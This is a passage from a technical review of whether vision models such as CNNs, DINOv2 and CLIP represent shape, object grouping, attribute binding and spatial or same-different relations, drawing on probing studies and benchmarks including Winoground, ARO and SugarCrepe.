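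An earlier paper by Baker and other colleagues, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, similarly concludes from a series of experiments that the networks encode short edges and the relations between neighbouring edges, but do not appear to represent global shape at all. Behaviour alone cannot establish that last claim. If a network gives the same answer for a normal and a flipped silhouette, its decision doesn't depend on the difference, but its earlier layers may still register it. According to Burgert and colleagues' literature review, other researchers have found that deeper layers of convolutional networks contain shape information that classification does not consistently use.

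Part of the difficulty may be in grouping fragments into a shape, which comes before representing their arrangement. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* reports an experiment in which people and networks had to identify which of 12 categories an object belonged to from its broken outline. Most of the networks stayed only slightly above chance at every level of fragmentation, while people's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%. Some networks struggled even with complete outlines, so the experiment doesn't separate a problem with grouping from a general weakness on line drawings.

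Newer work measures sensitivity to configuration directly instead of setting shape against texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of generated images in which the same local pieces are arranged to depict different objects. A bag-of-features model whose features are no larger than the pieces cannot name both objects correctly. Scores varied across 86 pretrained networks, and neither ImageNet accuracy nor the usual measure of shape bias fully explained the differences. Networks with higher scores also did better on other tests that depend on shape. Trained vision networks are therefore not inherently insensitive to configuration, although the images may cover only some of the ways parts can form a whole. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) study the mechanism in *When Models See Wholes*, starting from the premise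 that it is still an open question whether any current architecture perceives whole shapes as people do.

### Same or different?

Recognising an animal requires representing, at most, how the parts of one object are arranged. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) tested relations between objects in *Not-So-CLEVR*. They trained nine small convolutional networks, with two to six convolutional layers, on each of the 23 problems in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, which uses pictures of simple closed curves. Some problems concern spatial relations, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. Others ask whether two shapes are the same. The networks learned many of the spatial problems well but did consistently worse on the same-different problems.

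In one of the hardest problems, one shape is the mirror image of the other. People learned this rule from about six examples on average, but the best network was not significantly above chance after a million (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, a shorter account of the research).

Because the images differ from problem to problem, Kim and colleagues also built a test that uses the same images for both questions. Each image contains two or more small square patterns of random pixels. One network learns to tell whether the patterns are side by side or one above the other, and another learns to tell whether any two of them are identical. On the spatial question, accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100% in every run. The program generated new images throughout training, so the networks could not have succeeded by memorising individual images.

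This spatial result is the clearest evidence here that convolutional networks can represent arrangement when the task requires it. It also shows that their four rounds of pooling did not destroy the necessary information. However, these networks passed their final maps to fully connected layers, which can give each position its own weights, rather than averaging over the whole image. The task also does not require binding, because a network can detect that two patterns are side by side without recording which one is on the left.

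The same-different question was much harder, and it became harder as the area in which the patterns could appear grew. When that area was wider than 60 pixels, more than half of the ten runs never rose above chance, even with 20 million training images. Making the patterns larger had no such effect, although it greatly increased the number of possible patterns. Larger networks reached higher accuracy when they learned the task, but they more often failed to learn it.

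Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learn "subtraction templates". Each template gives positive weights to the pixels of one region and negative weights to those of another, so that identical patterns cancel out. It works for any pair of patterns, but only when they are a particular distance and direction apart. Two four-by-four patterns have about 6,300 possible combinations of distance and direction in a 60-pixel square, and about 62,000 in a 180-pixel square. This hypothesis explains why a larger area makes the task harder and larger patterns do not, but they did not examine the trained filters to confirm it.

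They then gave the network a separate image for each pattern, with the pattern in its original position. Two copies of the same convolutional network processed these images, and a classifier compared the outputs. The difficulty disappeared. Kim and colleagues argue from this that vision needs grouping and attention, probably through feedback, to handle abstract relations. The experiment shows that separating the objects is enough to make the comparison easy. But the researchers separated the objects themselves, so it doesn't show that a network without feedback could never learn to separate them.

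They also tested a relation network, which explicitly compares every pair of positions in the final convolutional maps. They trained it on coloured shapes, leaving out one of the 12 colour-shape combinations, such as the cyan square. On average, it failed to recognise sameness for the missing combination, even though its training data included cyan circles as well as squares in other colours.

### What pretraining changed

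*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* points out that other researchers soon cited these results as evidence that networks without feedback cannot learn same-different relations, a broader claim than the experiments had tested. Results from larger networks weakened that claim. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* cites work in which ResNets exceeded 99% accuracy on the basic same-different problem of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, while the shallower AlexNet remained at chance. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* reports that ResNets pretrained on ImageNet also exceeded 95% on four problems from the test, including the one with mirror images, after training on 400,000 pictures.

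High accuracy on such pictures doesn't prove that a network compares objects. The same review describes a method that solved many of the same-different problems from only 20 training images by measuring how strongly patterns repeat across the whole picture. Two identical shapes form a repeating pattern, so a method can find the answer from an image statistic without representing two objects.

A more demanding test uses a different kind of picture from those in training. Puebla and Bowers (2022) ran such a test and found that accuracy dropped sharply, even for ResNets, when the new pictures looked very different from the training pictures. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, repeated this kind of test with different pretraining. Their pictures showed pairs of squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured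 and textured shapes, or photographs of objects. They trained each network on 6,400 pictures of one kind and tested it on unseen objects of all four kinds.

A ResNet-50 trained from random weights on squiggles remained at chance, consistent with the earlier failures. A ResNet-50 that started as CLIP's image encoder, also trained on squiggles, reached 97.7% on new squiggles and averaged 83.9% on the other three kinds of picture. When trained on handwritten characters instead, it averaged 88.9% on the other kinds. When trained on photographs of objects, it scored 93.4% on coloured shapes but only 50.1% on squiggles. Tartaglini and colleagues suspect that colour and texture are easier to compare than shape, and that networks learn to compare shape more reliably when the training pictures contain nothing else.

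The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Kim and colleagues | Tartaglini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Small, with random starting weights | ResNet-50, with random or pretrained weights |
| Training on the task | 20 million images of pixel patterns | 6,400 pictures of one kind of object |
| What varies | Number and size of patterns, and the area they appear in | Kind of object, and type of pretraining |
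| Measure of success | How readily the network learns new random images | Accuracy on unseen objects, including other kinds |

Tartaglini and colleagues ran the same architecture with and without pretraining, so their results show that pretraining accounted for the difference in performance on squiggles, but not which part of pretraining mattered. CLIP's training set was far larger and more varied than ImageNet, and its captions may have included phrases such as "two of". *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) argues for another approach, meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

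A vision transformer with CLIP pretraining transferred better than the convolutional networks, averaging 97.8% after training on squiggles. It was also the only type of network to generalise consistently to realistic scenes, where two copies of an object may differ in rotation and lighting. The ResNet's success on flat pictures may therefore depend partly on matching pixels. Training also adjusted all of the network's weights, so the experiment shows that a pretrained convolutional network can learn to tell whether two objects are the same, but not that its original summary vector already recorded this. Because sameness is symmetric, a network can also pass these tests without recording which object fills which role.

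## What do vision transformers encode about which features belong together?

A vision transformer holds a vector for each patch rather than each object, so it has to learn which patches belong together. Researchers have separately tested whether it learns this, whether it keeps each object's attributes together, and whether it represents relations between objects.

### Which patches form one object

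Li and colleagues test grouping in token representations with a same-object probe on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. DINOv2 divides each photograph into 1,369 patches, and the probe gives two patches with vectors *x* and *y* the score *x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*. When *W* = *V*ᵀ*V* for a smaller matrix *V*, the score equals (*Vx*)·(*Vy*) + *b*, so the probe projects each vector onto a few coordinates and takes the dot product of the results. A logistic function turns the score into the probability that the two patches belong to the same object.

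For example, let *b* be −1, and suppose *V* maps two patches of a dog to (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) and a patch of a chair to (−1, 1). The two dog patches have a dot product of 3, which gives a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88 that they belong together. The first dog patch and the chair patch have a dot product of −2, a score of −3 and a probability of 0.05.

An encoder might pass this test by recognising categories alone, since a dog patch and a chair patch come from different objects. To check, Li and colleagues trained other probes that assign each patch to a category and then compare the categories. These did worse than the quadratic probe, so the patch vectors hold some information that separates individual objects. A probe with one weight per coordinate also did worse, which suggests that the signal is spread over combinations of coordinates.

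The best layer of DINOv2-Large reached 90.2% accuracy, against 72.6% for always answering "different". A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2% and CLIP 82.9%. MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, reached 76.3%, slightly below the 77.2% that a single learned threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings gives on this dataset.

In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues assigned the last three figures to different encoders, with CLIP at 84.2%, MAE at 82.9% and the supervised network at 76.3%. They explained the pattern by arguing that filling in a hidden patch should require knowing which object the patch belongs to, while ImageNet labels reward a network only for naming the main object. The corrected results contradict both explanations. In the abstract published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they describe the ability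 as reliable in DINO, CLIP and supervised networks but "markedly weaker in MAE". Because the encoders share an architecture, the comparison still shows that grouping depends on training, but it does not show which feature of the training produces it.

### How the signal rises and falls

Li and colleagues applied the probe across the layers of DINOv2-Large, using a test image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. Towards the middle, it increasingly grouped them by individual object. In the later layers, it began to group the cars together, and by the end it classified patches of the two identical cars as parts of one object.

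Position probably explains part of this. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches have identical content and identical position information, self-attention gives them identical outputs. So only position can distinguish matching patches of two identical cars. They also trained probes to read each patch's coordinates, and the error rose markedly at layer 21 of 24. The network seems to use position to distinguish similar objects, then discard it in favour of information about categories.

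Most photographs don't contain identical objects, so this late merging reduces accuracy less on ordinary images. Over ADE20K as a whole, accuracy peaks about 78% of the way through the network in DINOv2-Large and in the last layer in the smallest DINOv2. In CLIP and the supervised network, accuracy stays roughly level throughout.

The shuffling test exchanged the grouping part of the vectors among patches at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. This raised the training loss and lowered the overlap score for labelling each patch with a category from 44.1 to 39.2, a fall of 11%. Accuracy at outlining individual objects fell by 20%. Shuffling half of the patches had an intermediate effect on all three measures. When Li and colleagues gave all patches of an object their true shared signal, outlining improved but category labelling fell slightly, to 43.6. This is consistent with a signal that mainly separates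 individual objects. A useful further control would be to shuffle an equally large part of each vector that the probe does not use.

Attention weights also suggest, though more weakly, that the network uses the signal. In the middle layers, they correlate with the probe's scores at 0.16 to 0.20. Attention has many other functions, so the correlation would likely be modest even if grouping does guide attention.

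### How far the signal reaches

A probe can score well on random pairs without holding large objects together. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a study by a single independent researcher, measured how the probability of a "same object" answer changes with the distance *d* between two patches of one object. The results fit the curve

*P*(same | *d*) = *a*e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

where *c* is a floor that remains at any distance. For every λ patches of extra distance, the part above the floor shrinks to about 37% of its previous size.

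In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability for objects of at least 64 patches fell from 0.74 at distances under 3 patches to 0.50 at 22 to 32 patches. Smaller objects had almost the same curves over the distances they span, so distance mattered more than object size. On COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, the fit gave a λ of about 5.5 and a floor of about 0.43. For CLIP the values were 7.6 and 0.42. MAE had almost no signal to measure, since a random same-object pair outscored a random different-object pair only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. This near-chance result supports the corrected ranking.

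The probe was worst at joining patches within large objects. It correctly joined 97.5% of pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects of 64 patches or more. An encoder may therefore represent neighbouring patches of a bus as part of the same object without clearly representing that the front and back belong together.

Some of this decay may come from the probe. The study trained it on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, but patches of different objects are usually farther apart. Since patch vectors also encode position, a probe can learn that distant patches seldom belong together and score them lower. The study found the decay with three types of probe and concludes that it is a property of the representation. But all three were trained on pairs sampled in the same way, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of the training pairs.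 Training the probes on same-object and different-object pairs matched for distance would rule it out.

The study did match for distance for objects of the same class, such as two chairs. The probe recognised these as different 12 to 13 percentage points less often than objects of different classes. Raw similarity between the vectors accounted for less than half of this gap (4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3). Among small objects on COCO, the gap reached 27.8 points. Confusing the twin red cars is therefore an extreme case of a common error. The signal also links a part to its whole, such as a handle to a mug, as readily as it links two patches of the whole.

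### Measuring binding in bits

An encoder could mark every object's patches correctly and still lose the colours. To measure whether attributes stay with their objects, Huang and colleagues describe a scene with two lists. The feature code *F* records which colours and shapes are present, and the object code *O* records which combinations are present, such as "red square: yes, blue square: no". If *Z* is the embedding, its *binding information* is

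*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

Here *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the object code before one sees the embedding, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

This quantity includes credit for knowing the features, since an embedding that reveals only that nothing in the scene is red already rules out every red object. Huang and colleagues therefore also measure the information about objects that remains once the features are known. The object code determines the feature code, so the correction is a subtraction:

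*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*)

For the earlier pair of scenes with a square and a circle, the corrected measure counts the one bit that a bag of features lacks.

Nobody can compute *H*(*O* | *Z*) directly for a trained encoder, so Huang and colleagues estimate it from a probe's loss. A probe that gives probability *q* to the correct answer has a loss of −log₂ *q* bits. Its average loss equals *H*(*O* | *Z*) plus a penalty for how far its probabilities are from the best possible ones. The penalty is never negative, so apart from sampling error, the average loss can be higher than the remaining uncertainty but not lower. Subtracting this loss from *H*(*O*) therefore gives a lower bound on the binding information.

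One probe cannot list billions of possible scenes, so each probe predicts whether one combination is present, given the correct answers for the earlier combinations. In the two-object example, a probe given only the features assigns probability one half to there being a red square, which is a loss of one bit. Once that answer is given, it determines every other combination, so there is no further loss and the total is one bit, as it should be.

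The corrected measure is the difference between two such estimates, so it is not a lower bound. A poor feature probe underestimates *I*(*F*; *Z*), which makes the corrected measure too high.

### Eighteen objects in one scene

For their main test, Huang and colleagues generated pictures with 18 coloured shapes at random, non-overlapping positions. Each picture uses six of eight colours and six of eight shapes. These form 36 colour-shape combinations, and there are about 8.06 billion ways to pick 18 of them so that every chosen colour and shape occurs. If all are equally likely, the uncertainty about which 18 a picture contains is log₂ 8.06 billion, or 32.9 bits. The test pictures use 131 different choices of colours and shapes, which add log₂ 131, or 7.0 bits, for a total of 39.9 bits.

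The summary vector was DINOv2-Large's [CLS] token, an extra token that stands for the whole image. The researchers read it with linear and quadratic probes and a four-layer neural network. For the patch tokens, they used an attention probe, which learns a query for each combination, compares the query with every patch vector and averages the vectors, giving more weight to closer matches. A quadratic probe then reads the average.

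| Representation and probe | Loss on objects (bits) | Binding information (of 39.9 bits) | Beyond features (of 32.9 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Summary vector, quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Summary vector, four-layer network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| All patch tokens, attention | 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 |

The linear probe's 5.7 bits come almost entirely from knowing the features. The quadratic probe shows that the vector is nevertheless more than a bag of features. (Koishigarina and colleagues' linear probes did much better on CLIP's image vectors, but in scenes of only two objects.)

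Huang and colleagues also built a restricted quadratic probe to find out how the vector stores these pairings. The probe has one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape, and it multiplies the two projections. It has a sixth of the unrestricted probe's parameters but lost only 2.4 bits more. The encoder therefore seems to store much of the pairing as products of colour and shape, like Smolensky's tensor products, with less need for a separate code for every combination. However, all 64 combinations could occur in the training pictures, so the result doesn't show that the code extends to combinations the probe has never seen.

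The paper concludes that the summary vector encodes less than half of the binding information, but the experiment establishes only a lower bound of 19.4 bits. The neural network has about three million parameters but did only slightly better than the quadratic probe, which suggests that there is little more to find. A different probe, or more training pictures than the 39,200 used, might still recover more.

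An encoder could get the high score for patch tokens just by keeping a local description of each area of the picture. The objects don't overlap, so the colour and shape of a red square occupy the same small area, and the attention probe would only have to find it. The probe's largest weight did almost always fall on the target object. Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can hold more binding information than the image itself, so an encoder can only preserve that information, lose it or change its form. Here, patch tokens preserve nearly all of it, and the step to a single vector either loses about half or puts that half into a form these probes cannot decode.

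### Hidden objects and real photographs

Occlusion makes attributes harder to recover. Huang and colleagues rendered three-dimensional scenes from progressively lower camera heights, so that front objects hid more of those behind them. They tested a summary that combined DINOv2-Large's [CLS] vector with the average of its patch vectors. As the camera dropped, the share of binding information beyond features fell steadily from 58.7% to 45.0%. The finite-horizon study, by contrast, found that occlusion made almost no difference to grouping among objects of equal size. These findings are compatible because the first concerns attributes in a summary and the second concerns pairs of visible patches. Lowering the camera also changes perspective and apparent size, so occlusion may not account for the whole decline.

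The tests on real photographs used the 20 most frequent object classes in Visual Genome, a collection of images labelled with objects and their attributes. The same kind of summary captured 41.8% of the binding information for colours in DINOv2-Large and 45.8% in CLIP. For the 20 most frequent attributes of any kind, the figures were 47.0% and 39.9%. Raising CLIP's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels a side improved its score on every dataset, with the largest gain on coloured shapes, from 47.7% to 56.4%.

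These scores are similar to those on artificial scenes, but they rest on less reliable assumptions. The researchers could not control which objects appear together in photographs, so they estimated the initial uncertainty as if each object occurred independently. Real objects often appear together, as plates and forks do, so this estimate may be too high, and the scores may attribute to the embedding information that comes from these regularities. The method also treated a missing attribute label as a value of its own, so a probe may partly be predicting what annotators chose to mention.

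Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs a fixed vocabulary of discrete features. It can test whether a red square is present but cannot yet handle continuous properties such as exact size. The corrected measure also assumes that the objects determine which features are present, which may not hold when perception is noisy.

### Comparing two objects

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) investigated how vision transformers internally judge sameness, a problem that had troubled convolutional networks. They fine-tuned pretrained networks, adjusting their weights through further training on 6,400 images. In the simpler task, the network judges whether two objects match in both colour and shape. In the harder one, it sees two pairs of objects and judges whether they show the same relation. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or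 if neither does. Children younger than six struggle with this second task. Networks pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on both.

In the first layers of the fine-tuned CLIP network, patches of an object attended mostly to other patches of the same object, with a peak at layer 3. Attention to the other object of the pair peaked at layer 5 or 6, depending on the task. In the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaked after that. Lepori and colleagues call the within-object stage perceptual and the later stage relational. A network trained from random weights on the simpler task didn't develop these two stages, and neither did one with DINO pretraining on the harder task.

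Lepori and colleagues then changed the vectors to find out what each stage contributes. Given two objects that differ only in colour, they replaced the colour part of one object's vectors with the colour part from another image, so that the two should match. If the network then answers "same", the replaced part carries the colour information the network uses. In the early layers, they could change colour without disturbing shape and vice versa, so each object's tokens held both attributes in a separately editable form. From layer 5 onward, the changes no longer had the intended effect, presumably because the network had already compared the objects. The method learns which part of the vector to exchange, and critics have shown that such searches can find effects that don't reflect how the network normally works, but Lepori and colleagues report a control experiment that supports their reading.

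The network learned a comparison that extended beyond known objects, but not to arbitrary contents. The researchers gave both objects the same artificial colour vector and checked whether the network called them the same. It did well when the vector was the sum of two familiar colour vectors, less well when it was a blend of two, and failed when it was random.

In the harder task, CLIP also formed an intermediate judgement about whether each pair matched. A linear probe could decode "same" or "different" from a pair's tokens almost perfectly throughout the second half of the network, from layer 5 onward. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 made the network treat the pair as mismatched, whatever the objects looked like. The same change in deeper layers did not reliably affect the answer, so the network seems to have used the judgement in that form at only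 one stage.

Forcing a network to develop one stage or the other confirmed that both matter. A network trained from random weights on a limited set of colour-shape pairings scored 76.5% on the simpler task. Adding a training penalty that pushed colour and shape into separate parts of the vectors raised this to 94.6%, while a penalty that enforced the order of attention instead raised it to 93.9%. On the harder task, test accuracy was at most 54.4% with either penalty alone but 94.1% with both. The network trained with both scored only 77.4% on new pairings of colour and shape.

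Like the earlier same-different results, these come from networks that were trained further, not from the frozen encoders. Lepori and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the training objective. They also placed each object inside patch boundaries, whereas objects in photographs aren't aligned with patches.

### Left, right, in front and behind

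Unlike sameness, spatial relations have direction. If the car is to the left of the tree, the tree is not to the left of the car. In *Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations between Objects?*, Wen, Jayaraman and Gao (2024) defined such relations precisely, found that existing systems recognised them poorly, and proposed their own transformer designs for the task.

In *SpaRRTa*, Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) rendered realistic scenes with, for example, a car, a tree and a person. They trained probes on frozen encoders to tell whether the tree was left of, right of, in front of or behind the car, so chance accuracy is 25%. One version of the task defines these directions from the camera's viewpoint. The other defines them from the person's viewpoint, so the probe cannot rely on how the objects are arranged in the image.

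Accuracy depended heavily on how the probe combined the patch vectors. When the camera's viewpoint defined the answer, a linear probe on the plain average of the base-size DINOv2's patch vectors was right 60.5% of the time, averaged over five environments. A probe that learned a weighted average reached 88.1%, and one with four separate attention queries reached 93.2%. Learning the weighted average adds only 769 parameters, so the extra accuracy comes mostly from access to the right patches. When the person's viewpoint defined the answer, accuracy for the best of these probes fell to 69.7%.

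VGGT, which starts from DINOv2's weights and trains further on three-dimensional data, shows the same difference between tokens and summaries. With four queries, it scored highest of all the encoders from the camera's viewpoint, at 96.2%. But with the plain average of the patch tokens, it scored lower than the DINOv2 network of equal size that it started from. The additional training improved the spatial information in the patch tokens but not in their average.

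These scores show that direction is decodable, but not that the encoder itself represents "left of". Kargin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each set of objects and always measured direction from the same object in the set. Such a probe can learn to find the car and the tree and compare their positions itself. The encoder then only has to encode what is where, which patch tokens do almost by design. Training and test scenes also came from the same environments, so the results provide little evidence about new settings or objects.

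### Why one ability does not imply another

Grouping cannot substitute for relations such as "above", which depend on the order of the two objects. "Belongs to the same object as" is symmetric, and Li and colleagues force their probe's matrix to be symmetric too, so the score for (*x*, *y*) always equals the score for (*y*, *x*). A score for "above" has to change when the two are swapped. If *h*(*x*) is the height of patch *x* in the picture, the difference *h*(*x*) − *h*(*y*) can express "above" because swapping *x* and *y* changes its sign.

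An encoder can also represent attribute bindings without relations, or relations without attribute bindings. It may bind every colour to its shape without encoding which shape is higher, or encode that a square is above a circle but not which of them is red.

The encoders' rankings also differ between tests. The attribute column gives results for the joint summary on artificial 3D scenes. The other two columns give results for patch tokens, and the last column averages over five environments, with the camera as the viewpoint and four queries.

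| Encoder | Same object (baseline 72.6%) | Attribute binding beyond features | Direction between objects (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 61.0% | 93.2% |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 84.2% | not tested | 77.5% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 68.1% | 63.5% |
| MAE | 76.3% | not tested | 92.6% |

MAE barely groups patches, yet it nearly matches DINOv2 on direction. CLIP groups patches better than MAE but comes last on direction. It does beat DINOv2 on attributes in these scenes. The contrast between MAE and CLIP makes sense because filling in missing pixels requires a model to preserve what is where, while matching an image with a caption often doesn't.

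The experiments in the table also differ in other ways. The direction tests used smaller versions of the encoders and a different supervised network. Kargin and colleagues read the final layer by default, while Li and colleagues report results from each encoder's best layer. CLIP's training objective uses only its summary vector, so its final-layer patch tokens may be an unusually poor source of spatial detail.

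Role binding remains largely untested in these frozen encoders. The direction experiments specified in advance which object was the starting point, so the probes did not need to decode the roles from the embedding. A better test would use a single probe for both "the car is left of the tree" and "the tree is left of the car", or for pictures in which a dog either chases a cat or runs from it.

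## Does CLIP lose the pairing of attributes and objects, or fail to match it across image and text?

CLIP scored close to chance on swap tests with computer-generated scenes. Either the image or text encoder loses the pairing of attributes with objects, or both keep it but represent it in ways that CLIP's comparison cannot match. Only retraining can restore a pairing that an encoder has lost, but if the two representations are just mismatched, translating one into the other might be enough.

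### What contrastive training rewards

CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs through contrastive training. Each training step computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption in a batch of *N* pairs, which gives an *N* × *N* table with a row for each image and a column for each caption. A softmax turns each row into probabilities for which caption belongs to that image, and each column into probabilities for which image belongs to that caption. The loss is low when the true pairs get high probabilities.

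A batch might contain the captions "a horse eating grass", "a red car in the snow" and "two cats on a sofa". If the horse photograph has scaled similarities of 5, 1 and 0 with them, the true caption gets a probability of 0.98, and the loss for this image is 0.04 bits. A bag-of-words encoder, which ignores word order, can achieve this. If the caption "grass eating a horse" is added to the batch, this encoder gives it the same vector as the true caption, so both captions score 5. The probability of the true caption drops to 0.49, and the loss rises to 1.02 bits. However well the encoder recognises horses and grass, the loss for this image cannot fall below one bit, which is the missing bit of the earlier calculation.

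Batches drawn from the web rarely contain both an image's caption and a version of it with the attributes swapped. If one image in a thousand shares a batch with such a swapped caption, a bag-of-words model's loss is only about 0.001 bits per image higher, on average, than that of a model that matches attributes to objects. Contrastive training therefore rewards CLIP very little for matching these pairings.

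Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, made this argument and tested part of it. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and had CLIP and three similar models match the captions with their images. Most of the models lost little accuracy. The same happened when the researchers cut the images into pieces and shuffled the pieces. A model can therefore pass standard retrieval tests without using the order of the words or image pieces. These models may still encode order, because a model that encodes it could also find the right caption from the words alone.

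### The same words in a different order

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built a test that a bag of words cannot pass. It has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words or word parts in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". Let *s*(*C*, *I*) be a model's score for caption *C* and image *I*, where *C*₀ belongs to *I*₀ and *C*₁ to *I*₁. The model earns credit as follows:

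- Text score: *s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀) and *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁), so it picks the right caption for both images.
- Image score: *s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁) and *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀), so it picks the right image for both captions.
- Group score: it meets all four conditions.

Random scores would satisfy each of the first two conditions a quarter of the time. For the group score, the two correct pairings must have the two highest of the four scores, which happens by chance a sixth of the time.

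| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

CLIP's image and group scores are below chance, but no worse than those of a bag-of-words model, which would score zero on all three measures. Such a model ignores word order, so it would give both captions the same score for any image and never satisfy the strict inequalities. CLIP's image score of 10.5% means that it often gave the same image the higher score for both captions, as a model nearly insensitive to word order would.

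CLIP's text score is also higher because of 26 unusual examples. In some of these, the swap changes the words themselves, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", so the captions differ even as bags of words. CLIP's text score was 80.8% on the 26 examples, slightly above people's 76.9%, but only about 27% on the other 374.

But Winoground tests more than binding. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), an analysis found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. The benchmark also has only 400 examples, too few to measure particular kinds of relation precisely.

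### Attributes and relations on a larger scale

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, ARO, from the labelled photographs of Visual Genome. Its attribution part has 28,748 cases that swap two attributes, for example changing "the crouched cat and the open door" to "the open cat and the crouched door". Its relation part covers 48 relations and has 23,937 cases that swap the two objects, for example changing "the dog is behind the tree" to "the tree is behind the dog". Each image is cropped around the two objects so that both take up a fair share of it, and a model should not fail merely because an object is tiny.

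CLIP picked the right caption in 62% of the attribution cases and 63% of the relation cases, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over types of relation, it scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. Results from two other vision-language models show that good attribute binding does not guarantee good role binding. BLIP scored 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs, and FLAVA scored 73% on attributes but 25% on relations. A model that ignored order would score about 50%, so something else must have made FLAVA consistently favour the wrong order.

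ARO also tests word order in general. The model chooses between a caption and four scrambled versions of it, so chance is 20%. CLIP scored 46% on COCO captions and 59% on Flickr30k captions. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes common models' results on ARO as usually better than chance but far from satisfying.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proposed a remedy, NegCLIP, which is CLIP fine-tuned on COCO. They added a wrong caption for every image by swapping nouns, adjectives or phrases in the true one, and they put similar-looking images in the same batch. NegCLIP scored 81% on relations, 71% on attributes and 86% on the order of COCO captions. This supports their account of training, because CLIP improved once the batches made word order useful, but the improvement has a second possible explanation.

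### Captions that a model can reject without the image

A reader can reject "the grass is eating the horse" or a scrambled sentence without seeing a photograph. Hsieh and colleagues (2023), who built the SugarCrepe benchmark, gave the captions of earlier benchmarks to text-only models that judge whether a sentence is plausible or grammatical. These models outperformed the best vision-language models. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect a preference for sensible sentences.

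For SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had a language model write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible. They then filtered the examples so that plausibility no longer revealed the correct caption. They retested methods like NegCLIP and found that earlier benchmarks had greatly overestimated the improvement from these methods.

Only the "swap" cases in SugarCrepe test binding. They keep the same words but exchange their places, as in "a white train with a yellow front" and "a yellow train with a white front". The "add" cases insert something that is not in the image, and the "replace" cases change one word, such as describing a standing zebra as "running". A bag-of-words model can detect both of these changes. Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP scored only 62% on swaps, compared with 73% on additions and 80% on replacements.

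What'sUp, by Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), removes the plausibility cue in another way. Each set of photographs shows the same two objects in different positions, such as a dog on a table and the same dog under it. Each caption is true of only one photograph in its set, so always choosing the same caption would score no better than chance. Koishigarina and colleagues report that CLIP scores 31%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four captions. On two larger sets of spatial captions for ordinary photographs, COCO-Spatial and GQA-Spatial, CLIP scored 47%, slightly below the chance level of 50%.

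These scores are for models from 2021 to 2023, and newer encoders trained with other data or other losses may do better. CLIP itself still has the weakness, and many systems still use it. Two papers, from December 2025 and October 2026, propose ways to correct the weakness without retraining.

### What the text encoder keeps

A second paper, *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), tested the text encoder on its own by training a decoder to reconstruct captions from their summary vectors, without any images. If the decoder writes "a blue cube and a red sphere" when the caption was "a red cube and a blue sphere", the vector may not have kept the pairing. Reconstruction from CLIP's vectors got worse as captions grew more complex, with errors in relations between objects, attribute assignment, counting and negation. Some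 other text encoders did much better.

The models were better at matching captions to images when the decoder could reconstruct the captions. Kamath, Hessel and Chang concluded that recoverability from text is necessary but not sufficient for correct matching. However, a failed reconstruction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better decoder might have recovered more.

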